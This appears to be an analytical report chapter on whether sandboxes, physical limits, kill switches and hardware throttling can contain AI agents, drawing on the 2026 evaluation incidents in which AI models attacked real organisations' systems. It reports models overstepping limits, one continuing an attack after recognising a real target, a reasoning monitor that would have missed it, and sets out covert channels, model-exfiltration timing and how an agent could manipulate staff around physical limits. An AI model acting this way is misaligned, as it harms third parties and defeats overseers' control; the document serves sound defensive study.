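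The two sides disagree less about systems beyond human level, where even Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect simple guards to work. Their main disagreement is therefore about the stage just before that, including how long it will last and whether dangerous systems will reveal themselves during it.

But an AI's skills don't all improve together, so "human level" is a poor guide to when a particular barrier will fail. A sandbox becomes unreliable once the agent is better at finding software flaws than the people who maintain it, even if the agent is still mediocre at chemistry. Human review becomes unreliable once the agent can consistently mislead the reviewer. The pump's top speed depends on neither skill, so the laboratory may have to replace its sandbox years before it has to reconsider the pump.

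## Whether sandboxes contain AI agents

Until the summer of 2026, the argument about whether barriers can contain AI agents rested mostly on reasoning. That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had acted on other people's computer systems during tests. One sandbox had flaws that nobody knew about, another had an unnoticed internet connection, and a third had internet access that its operators had deliberately switched on.

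### Least privilege and the confinement problem

The ideas behind sandboxes are about fifty years old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed principles for designing secure computers, including least privilege and complete mediation. Least privilege means that a program gets only the permissions it needs for its job. The laboratory's agent has to read past results and send commands to the pump, so it can do both but has no access to the payroll. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access, even one it has allowed before. If the system reused the result of a check made at nine, the agent could still open a folder after the laboratory withdrew its access at noon.

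Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because people want to use them for open-ended work. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) describes how difficult it is to balance restricting an agent's permissions with letting it do many things that need them.

Even a program with few permissions may be able to leak information, as Butler Lampson explained in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Suppose a company runs somebody else's program on its confidential accounts. The program could copy the accounts to a file that the program's owner can read. If the computer prevents that, the program could hide a message in the bill for its services. It could also alternate between working the processor hard and leaving it idle, in a pattern that another program on the same machine can detect. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, because nobody designed the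 processor's workload for communication.

The laboratory's order form has the same weakness. If the agent may order any whole number of millilitres up to 1,000, each order can carry almost 10 bits, enough to select one of 1,000 prearranged messages. Cutting the agent off from everything would close the channel, but Lampson considered total isolation impractical. Limits on outbound data can at least slow such channels.

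### Four levels of isolation

A sandbox can separate an agent from the rest of the laboratory's computers in several ways. Each depends on some piece of software or hardware having no flaw the agent can exploit.

| Level | How it separates the agent | What the laboratory has to trust | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The operating system blocks some of the program's requests, such as opening certain files | The operating system's core (the kernel) and the list of permissions | Almost no speed, but the list is hard to get right and useful programs may stop working |
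| Container | The program gets its own view of files and networks but shares the kernel with other programs | The kernel, the container software and its settings | Little speed, plus the work of packaging everything the agent needs |
| Virtual machine | The agent gets a whole operating system on simulated hardware | The hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) and the processor | More memory, a slower start and more trouble connecting instruments |
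| Separate hardware | The agent gets its own computer | Whatever still connects that computer to others | Another machine to buy and maintain, which is slow to reset between experiments |

The main advantage of a virtual machine over a container is that it gives the agent less to attack. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, while a hypervisor can be far smaller. Containers also have dependencies of their own, such as the host computer's settings and the origin of the packaged software (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026, *AI Sandboxes*). Virtual machines that share a processor can still have covert channels between them, but separate hardware removes these channels.

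None of these levels does much to limit what an agent can do over an open network connection. An agent in a well-built virtual machine can still attack any computer the machine can reach over the internet. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore grades computing isolation and network isolation separately. Its computing scale runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to an agent on dedicated hardware. Its four network levels run from unrestricted access to no external network, with the AI model running locally.

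How a restriction takes effect also matters. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale for this from 0 to 4. A restriction scores 1 if the program can ignore it, 2 if the program can't get round it but an operator could change the settings, and 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly. An instruction to the agent, such as "do not use the internet", scores at most 1.

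### A barrier and a test site

"Sandbox" can also mean a place to test AI systems, such as a simulator or a supervised trial. A sandbox can be a good barrier but a poor test site, or the reverse. For example, an agent that spends a month in a sealed virtual machine with no pump to control harms nobody, but the laboratory learns nothing about how it handles pumps.

Singh and his co-authors at Fujitsu describe a test sandbox as a list of eight parts:

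*S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*).

If the laboratory wanted to test its agent with water before giving it any reagents, the parts might be these:

| Part | Meaning | In the laboratory's trial |
|---|---|---|
| *U* | The system under test | The agent |
| *E* | The model of its environment | Simulated reactions and a real pump full of water |
| *B* | The boundary | A virtual machine with no network, and a tray under the pump |
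| *C* | What the testers can vary | The tasks, and faults in the thermometer |
| *M* | Measurement | Records of each command and the flow of water |
| *I* | Means of intervening | A switch that cuts the pump's power |
| *A* | The evidence kept | The records, software versions and calibrations |
| *R* | Residual risk | Real chemicals, and faults that nobody tried |

The list makes missing parts easy to see. For example, if nobody recorded the flow of water, the trial can't support a claim about how fast the agent pumps.

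Singh and colleagues then ask how strong a claim a trial can support. They grade the evidence on up to fifteen points, including containment, timing and realism, as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. For a claim *D*, let Rel(*D*) be the points that the claim can't do without, and let *e*(*d*) be the grade on point *d*. The weakest-link rule caps the strength of the claim at the lowest of these grades:

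*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over every *d* in Rel(*D*).

One of their examples is an agent that does well in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with imitation websites and software tools. Someone concludes from this that the agent can safely use real accounts. If the testers kept complete records and can repeat the trial, observability and reproducibility are rated Strong. If they never planted hostile instructions for the agent to read and left out actions that can't be undone, the evidence about attacks and real consequences is Weak. Nothing shows that permission checks would contain an agent with real accounts, so containment is rated Absent, and so is support for the whole claim. The trial still supports a narrower claim, that the agent completed its tasks with the permissions it had in the sandbox.

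The rule's main practical value is that running another million tasks would not raise the cap, because more tasks provide no evidence about real accounts. The rule doesn't give a probability of safety, and Singh and colleagues note that even Strong grades on every point wouldn't prove that the evidence is sufficient. The result also depends on who chooses the relevant points and assigns the grades.

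Making a sandbox more realistic for testing often makes it less secure. For example, tests of an agent's hacking ability are more realistic if the agent can use the internet, as a human attacker would, but internet access makes the sandbox's boundary much weaker.

### An open connection that nobody noticed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a restricted environment and reached another company's systems. In response, Anthropic searched its records for cases where its model Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed.

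Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

In each run, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment, had left the internet connection open, so Claude didn't have to break through anything to use it.

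The earliest of these runs took place in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress criticises the delay of about three months and points out that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The office also argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support that criticism, although the review itself was quick.

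The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was dealing with a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but decided that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the models' own aims or judgement, but later revised this view. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that its reasoning had been biased towards continuing. The research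 model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns. A better-behaved model would have done no harm with the open connection, but the laboratory can't count on having one.

### What one run in 23,500 measures

Anthropic found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of 141,006 reviewed runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure the chance that a sandbox fails.

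A failure rate for sandboxes would need a denominator other than the 141,006 runs. Anthropic chose those runs because it thought Claude could have obtained internet access in them, but Claude could only misuse a connection that was actually open. Six runs with misuse could mean that 60 runs had an open connection and Claude misused it in 10% of them, or that 60,000 runs had one and Claude misused it in 0.01% of them. In the second case, the environments would be much worse and the model much better behaved.

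The six runs also weren't independent. The four that affected one organisation used the same scenario, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Counting those four as one event gives a total of three events, or about 1 in 47,000 runs.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August in a further set of transcripts of runs with internet access. This was the earliest incident, and it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no other case as serious. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the first figure, mostly because Anthropic counted a much broader set of transcripts.

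None of these rates applies to ordinary use, because Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Those filters were therefore not there as another layer of protection when the sandbox failed.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some idea of how often agents misuse an open connection. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of them, about 1 in 12, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One of the ten involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine involved Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. AISI counted attempts as well as successes, and its exercise was unusually hard, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. But they suggest that Anthropic's rate of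 1 in 23,500 would have been much higher if more of the connections had been open.

AISI ran its agents in virtual machines, and none of them escaped into the institute's other systems. But none of them tried to break out, so this is little evidence of how well the virtual machines would contain an agent that did.

### What would have helped, and what changed

Anthropic names several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, monitoring the runs as they happened, and having both companies read the transcripts or network records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic also thinks Claude might have behaved differently if its instructions had said that it did have internet access, or had stated clearly which systems it could attack.

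These are ordinary precautions, and the first takes little effort. A program inside the environment tries to contact an outside address, and if it gets an answer, the evaluation doesn't start. Nobody had tested the boundary, so under the weakest-link rule the evidence for containment was Absent or close to it, no matter how many runs had finished without trouble.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company paused its evaluations of hacking ability while it added more layers. A classifier now checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk sandboxes for hacking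 tests to stronger isolation.

Outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow a set of rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. It connects only to the AI model, and someone checks this before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the model itself looks for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
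- The testers confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it doesn't.
- The instructions say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".
- A monitor watches each run and can end it.

The rule about wording matters if the sandbox leaks. The statement "you do not have internet access" would then be false, and it would give the agent a reason to think that a real system is part of the exercise. An instruction not to use the internet would still make sense.

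Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the incidents reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was a simulation.

### Official advice since the incidents

As early as May, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several national agencies, said that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Controlling reagents and a heater probably isn't a low-risk task.

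The NCSC's interim advice, which followed on 20 August, recommends that agents always run in a sandbox, with network access denied by default and exceptions only for the connections they need. For the riskiest work, the NCSC prefers a disconnected environment with all the tools downloaded in advance. Each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials, which a separate program can add to requests without exposing them to the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the AI model should run separately where possible. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance to replace this advice.

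In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. Despite the title, they are for companies that train or test today's most capable agents. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. Tricking an agent into doing harm doesn't count, because the agent is following a hostile instruction.

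National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices include least privilege, single-use computers, and a short list of permitted connections, all routed through a monitored gateway. Operators should design their controls expecting agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should also attack their own controls before relying on them, and check that every layer works before restarting agents after an incident.

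AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most evaluations around the start of October, after tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring of runs in progress.

This advice still relies on sandboxes, but it treats each one as likely to have a gap. The American practices are voluntary, so they will reduce risk only where companies follow them.

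### Badly run, or unable to keep up?

The sandboxes in these incidents may simply have been badly run. The chief executive of Coder takes this view in TechRadar, calling talk of AI escapes a red herring and saying that many sandboxes are poorly constructed and easy to leave. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but Anthropic's case fits his description well. Nobody checked the connection, and Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The same firm's environment also gave OpenAI's models internet access by mistake, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August. We can learn little about what a careful operator could achieve from a fault that a simple connection test would find.

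The other reading is that sandboxes can't keep up with the agents inside them, and OpenAI's case is the better evidence for this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested and validated its sandbox, and that the models got out through previously unknown flaws. Checking the settings more carefully would not have revealed them.

But stronger sandboxes than that one were available. Gold reports in *What went wrong* that Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that the sandbox was not completely cut off from networks and that companies should confine test models more aggressively. OpenAI has since begun moving to more isolated sandboxes. The incident shows, worryingly, that agents can defeat a sandbox that its operators had checked, but it does not show that they could defeat separate hardware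 with no network connection.

The two readings also overlap, because how much a mistake matters depends on what the agent can do. An open connection does little harm if the agent can't do anything with it. AISI says it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. People will keep making configuration errors, and a more capable agent will exploit a larger share of them, so an operator can have more incidents without becoming more careless.

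On the public evidence, badly operated sandboxes explain Anthropic's incidents and part of OpenAI's. It is unclear whether good operation is enough, because few people have published tests of the best sandboxes against the best agents. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its own sandbox software, although models did use misconfigurations inside it. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of those models were presumably not trying to break out.

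A direct test would tell the models to escape. An independent team would first check that the sandbox was set up correctly, to rule out escapes caused by careless mistakes. The testers would run the test inside a second sandbox with no internet access and repeat it with each new model, allowing the same time and computing power. If escapes stopped once people had fixed the configuration errors, and newer models did no better than older ones, the problem would have been badly run sandboxes. If newer models kept finding unknown flaws in correctly configured sandboxes faster than engineers could repair them, that type of sandbox would not be keeping up with the models. Running the test at all four levels of isolation would show whether the problem is limited to containers or extends to virtual machines.

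Investigators could also sort real incidents by whether they were caused by configuration errors, known but unrepaired flaws, or previously unknown flaws. If the share caused by unknown flaws grew, that would suggest that sandboxes can't keep up with AI agents, provided that companies disclosed minor incidents as well as serious ones.

Such tests would have to be large. By the rule of three, if a model fails to escape in 3,000 attempts, testers can be 95% confident that it escapes at most once in 1,000 attempts. That rate would still allow about 141 escapes in 141,006 runs if the model tried equally hard in each. To bring the expected number below one, testers would need about 423,000 failed attempts, and they would have to repeat the tests for each new model.

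## Whether physical constraints hold

Unlike a sandbox, the slow pump needs no new tests when the laboratory buys a more capable agent, which is the appeal of Young's "can't". But limits on machines have also failed, sometimes without any clever software. In one famous case, designers left out barriers that an earlier machine had. In another case, designers widened a limit after they had already analysed its safety.

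### A radiotherapy machine without its old interlocks

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software for protection and chose not to duplicate all of this hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known cases in which the machine massively overdosed a patient between June 1985 and January 1987.

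In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected the mistake. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. The screen showed that the beam was ready, so she started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals didn't explain, and its display showed that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed the key to continue. His doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations estimated that he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. In April the same sequence of keystrokes led to a fatal overdose for a second patient.

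The Therac-20 had the same error in its software. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped sometimes three times a week when a new class of students started using it, and then not at all for months. After the deaths in Texas, Frank Borger, the physicist there, traced the blown fuses to this error. The machine's protective circuits had stopped the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

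Accidents rarely provide such a clear comparison, and this one strongly favours hardware interlocks. But the interlocks also hid the error. Nobody in Chicago was hurt, so nobody had a pressing reason to find out why the fuses kept blowing. Meanwhile, AECL had reused Therac-20 routines in the new machine. The laboratory should therefore record and investigate every time a barrier stops the agent.

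AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave, without justification, a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy. After an overdose in Ontario, AECL modified the machines and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed burns, that claim helped persuade the hospital's staff that the machine couldn't have caused them.

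Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its software alone. AECL, which made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, added hardware safeguards after a recall in 1987, but the wider trend away from such safeguards continued. In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

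### A limit that grew after the safety analysis

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a program, MCAS, that could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the safety analysis it gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that MCAS could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests then showed that MCAS needed more power at low speeds, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the analysis still had the old figure and that some FAA engineers didn't know about the new one.

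MCAS could also activate again after the pilots countered it, so two activations could tilt the stabiliser almost to its limit. On one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The MCAS limit was a number in a program, so raising it required no new parts. Speeding up the laboratory's pump would require a new motor, and a colleague might ask why it was needed. But the laboratory could still repeat Boeing's mistake if it fitted a faster pump for a new reaction and kept relying on the old calculation of the heat released.

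### How fast a robot arm may move

Robot arms that work beside people have unusually precise limits. A technical specification from 2016, ISO/TS 15066, sets out a method called power and force limiting, which allows an arm to touch a person as long as the contact stays below a set force. The 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2, includes the same limits. For a given part of the body, the arm's top speed is

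*v* = *F* / √(*μk*).

Here *F* is the largest force allowed on that part of the body, and *k* is its stiffness if we treat it as a spring. The reduced mass, *μ*, combines the effective mass of the body part, *m*_H, with that of the robot, *m*_R:

1/*μ* = 1/*m*_H + 1/*m*_R.

The standard's simple rule for *m*_R is half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the whole of its load.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the formula from conservation of momentum and energy. When the arm hits someone, it squeezes the tissue until the arm and the body part move at the same speed. By then the tissue has absorbed ½*μv*² of energy. A spring squeezed with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*, and setting the two energies equal gives the formula.

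Suppose the laboratory's arm has 16 kg of moving parts and carries 2 kg, so *m*_R is 10 kg. It might hit a technician in the chest. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the standard's values for the chest as an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a maximum force of 140 newtons. The standard allows twice that force if the contact lasts less than half a second. The reduced mass is 8 kg, so

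*v* = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 metres per second,

which is less than half of normal walking speed. The result changes a great deal with the kind of contact:

| Contact | *F* (newtons) | *k* (newtons per metre) | *μ* (kg) | Top speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, brief blow | 280 | 25,000 | 8 | 0.63 |
| Hand, free to move away | 280 | 75,000 | 0.57 | 1.36 |
| Hand, pressed against a bench | 140 | 75,000 | 10 | 0.16 |
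| Chest, hit by a 1 mm² pipette tip | 2.4 | 25,000 | 8 | 0.005 |

The third row treats the hand as immovable, so *μ* is the robot's effective mass. The last row uses the standard's pressure limit, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives as 240 newtons per square centimetre for a brief blow to the chest. An arm moving at five millimetres a second would be nearly useless, so the laboratory would do better to shield the tip.

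An arm's safe speed therefore depends on what it is holding and on where people can put their hands. The 2025 standard reflects this because, as Zanella and colleagues explain, only a particular application of a robot can now qualify as "collaborative", not the robot itself. The formula covers only the collision, so a gentle bump can still cause a serious burn if the arm is carrying an open beaker of acid. ISO (2025) excludes loads such as acids and bases from the standard's scope, so a chemistry laboratory has to analyse them separately.

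The force limits come largely from a study of 100 healthy adults, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the body until it began to hurt. Pain usually starts before injury, which provides a safety margin, but that margin might be smaller for frail people. Treating tissue as a perfect spring is also a simplification.

### What people give up for speed

Most versions of power and force limiting keep the arm slow even when nobody is near it (*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, 2024). Some researchers therefore let the arm speed up when people are far away, which saves time but only works if the robot reliably detects people.

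Other ways of gaining speed also make safety depend on sensors or software working. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) measured a safe speed of 0.45 metres per second in a clamping test, where the standard's formula allowed only 0.13. The robot had a padded skin that triggered an emergency stop on contact. The standard may be stricter than necessary, but the higher speed is safe only if the skin's sensor and the stop both work. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi programmed a controller to make an arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which raises its permitted speed. If that program fails, the arm responds with its full mass while moving too fast for that mass.

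In each case, people gain speed by relying on a sensor or a program instead of a physical limit. Many arms can also move much faster than 0.63 metres per second, so even the basic limit is often a setting in a safety controller. That setting can still be a good safeguard if the controller is simple and the agent can't change it, but it is less reliable than the limit set by the pump's motor and more reliable than MCAS's 0.6-degree limit.

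### Robots and instruments under a language model

With large AI models, people can now state a machine's limits in words, but the model may not respect them. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* with 164 pairs of a picture and a limit. For example, a model might be told that its robot cannot lift anything over 20 kg and then asked to point to the objects it could handle. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of responses pointed to at least one object that the limit ruled out.

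The models date from September 2025, so current ones probably do better. The test was deliberately hard, since every picture contained at least one forbidden object. Models made fewer errors when given more time to reason, and Jindal and colleagues trained models that did better than all the others. But the leading models they tested could already name the most likely injury in a written scenario more than 90% of the time, so a model can evidently be good at identifying dangers and still break a limit it has just been given.

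A motor that can't lift more than 20 kg enforces the weight limit whichever object the model picks. But the leading models did worst on limits that depend on the shape of the robot's gripper, such as not picking up an object that would swing out of its grasp. Such drops are much harder to prevent with a simple device, because a motor with a 20 kg limit would still lift a lopsided bottle of acid and then drop it.

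*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field and divides a robot into four layers: the physical parts, the operating software, the decision-making, and the remote computers and data. It calls the physical layer the last line of defence against physical harm. Like *Safe-SDL*, it recommends that developers check each plan against physical constraints and block unsafe commands while the robot is running, because filters on a model's text don't check whether an action is physically safe. Faults can also start in the physical layer. For example, if an attacker feeds false signals to a robot's laser scanner, sound decision-making software may steer the robot into a person.

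The Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic has released to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers, sets out how agents connect to instruments. Each device gets a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "read the temperature" or "set the temperature". The driver also produces a file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply. Agents have used the standard to run robot arms, liquid handlers and lasers. They can also write scripts that run the equipment without the model reasoning at each step.

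A shared list of limits improves on paper manuals and technicians' memories, but someone has to supply the right information. Users can describe a device themselves or let an agent interview them, so an agent may help write the description of a machine it later operates. If someone enters 5 millilitres a second for the laboratory's pump instead of 0.5, the file will be wrong, but the slow motor will still protect the flask.

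Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to explain to Claude that errors from foaming samples were physical problems, not software bugs. Anthropic and its partners are still building safety evaluations for the standard, so there is little evidence yet of how well the standard's limits work.

### Network cables and data caps

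The simplest physical constraint on a computer that runs AI is to give it no network cable or wireless hardware, which leaves the agent no ordinary way to send anything out. But people still carry data in and out. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably reached their disconnected control systems on a USB stick.

A less drastic option is to cap the rate at which data can leave. Suppose a developer wants to prevent the theft of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. A copy takes 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If the only connection carries 10 megabits a second, sending the copy takes

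1.6 × 10¹³ / 10⁷ = 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18.5 days.

At a gigabit a second it would take less than four and a half hours. The slow connection can still carry about 200,000 English words a second, which is plenty for a team that mainly exchanges text with the model. An old network card that can't go any faster would enforce the cap physically.

An eighteen-day transfer helps only if somebody checks the traffic in that time. A weekly check would give the developer at least two chances to notice the theft. To avoid attention, a thief might use only 1% of the connection, but the transfer would then take about five years. A thief who used the full connection and compressed the model to a quarter of its size, losing some quality, would need less than five days.

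How low the cap can be set also depends on how much data the developer has to send. A popular service might need a connection 1,000 times as fast, and a copy of the model could then be sent out in 27 minutes. Data caps are therefore better suited to research and testing sites than to the servers behind a public chatbot. They also barely protect small secrets, since a one-megabyte file can be sent out in less than a second even at the slow rate.

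### Slowing down the chip

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Ma and Forzani of Princeton University propose slowing down an AI model while it is running by placing an adjustable limit on the chip's access to memory. They argue that shutting down the whole chip also stops any harmless work on it, and that operators often can't tell whether a model is dangerous enough to justify that.

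Their simulations of an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, show why one control isn't enough. A language model first processes its prompt and then writes its answer piece by piece. Reducing the chip's shared cache, a small store of fast memory, to an eighth of its size cut performance by up to 80% during prompt processing but had almost no effect on writing. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance during writing instead, with almost no effect on prompt processing. The proposal therefore has four controls, which operators can combine. The controls would add fewer than about 10,000 simple storage circuits to a chip, a negligible number, and the chip would settle at its new speed in well under a thousandth of a second.

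Throttling an agent by 80% makes the same work take five times as long. If a reviewer has a 20% chance each day of spotting an agent's search for a way out of its sandbox, stretching that search from one day to five cuts the agent's chance of going unnoticed from 80% to 33%. The gain could be smaller, because agents spend some time waiting for other programs, which throttling doesn't slow down.

The agent also eventually produces the same answers, so throttling doesn't help if a single answer is dangerous. Something also has to trigger the throttling. Ma and Forzani leave detection to others and suggest either a monitor on the chip, which would need advances in understanding what models are computing, or a cryptographically signed order from a trusted authority. They assume that an AI or a human attacker may control all the software but can't alter the chip. This division between software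 and hardware is sensible, but so far nobody has tested it on a real chip.

Other proposals would build rules into AI chips, for example by making a chip report what it is used for or stop working without a current licence. Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens. According to Ma and Forzani, such proposals mostly address people who shouldn't have the chips, and the enforcement mechanisms largely remain policy ideas without a design that engineers could build. Export controls already limit which chips some countries can buy, but they don't restrain a model running on a chip that its owner is allowed to have.

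### Cutting the power, and the AI Kill Switch Act

A switch in the power cable can shut down a computer whatever its software is doing. But in the laboratory, turning off the agent's computer could leave the pump carrying out the last command it received, so the pump needs to stop by itself when it loses contact with the computer. Cutting the power also doesn't stop copies of the agent running elsewhere.

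Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown.

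Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says the bill would require developers to be able to refuse new requests, block users, reduce a system's computing power, disable individual abilities, or shut the system down. Despite its name, the bill doesn't require a physical switch. Government orders would have to be proportionate to the danger, and the company would carry them out because the government would have no access to its servers. The government could issue an order if, for example, an AI sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors, or caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct.

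The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time if an agent is copying itself to other computers. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

The bill might not apply to the incident that prompted it, the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside users, whereas the breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

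Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of "a false baseline of safety", where companies do only what the law requires. That worry applies to any minimum standard and isn't much of a reason to have none. His doubt about speed is more serious, because even a well-designed switch won't help if a developer hasn't noticed that its agent is on someone else's network, as happened to Anthropic for months.

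### Owners, and ways round the machine

The owner of a physical limit is often the person best placed to defeat it. The laboratory's slow pump takes 100 seconds to empty the 50-millilitre reservoir, and a pump ten times as fast would take 10. Over 2,000 experiments a year, the faster pump would save 50 hours. The owner can easily see that saving, but not the fires that the slow pump prevents. Leveson and Turner likewise describe companies deciding that hardware interlocks aren't worth the expense.

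The laboratory can make removal harder by sealing the pump, requiring a second signature for any change, and repeating the heat calculation before installing the new part. These measures still rely on people, so over several years even a motor's top speed depends partly on whether staff follow policy.

The agent can't replace the motor itself, but it may be able to get help. It could write to a technician, giving a plausible reason to fit a larger reservoir. If it has an ordering account, it could pay an outside laboratory with a faster pump to run the reaction. It could also give the chemist a recipe with a mistake in it, which she might follow by hand at another bench. An agent might do all three without intending harm, simply to finish its experiments on time. None of this takes force or speed, so the limits on the arm and the pump don't apply. The outcome then depends on whether the technician,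 the outside laboratory or the chemist notices that something is wrong.

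## Whether human overseers catch what other safeguards miss

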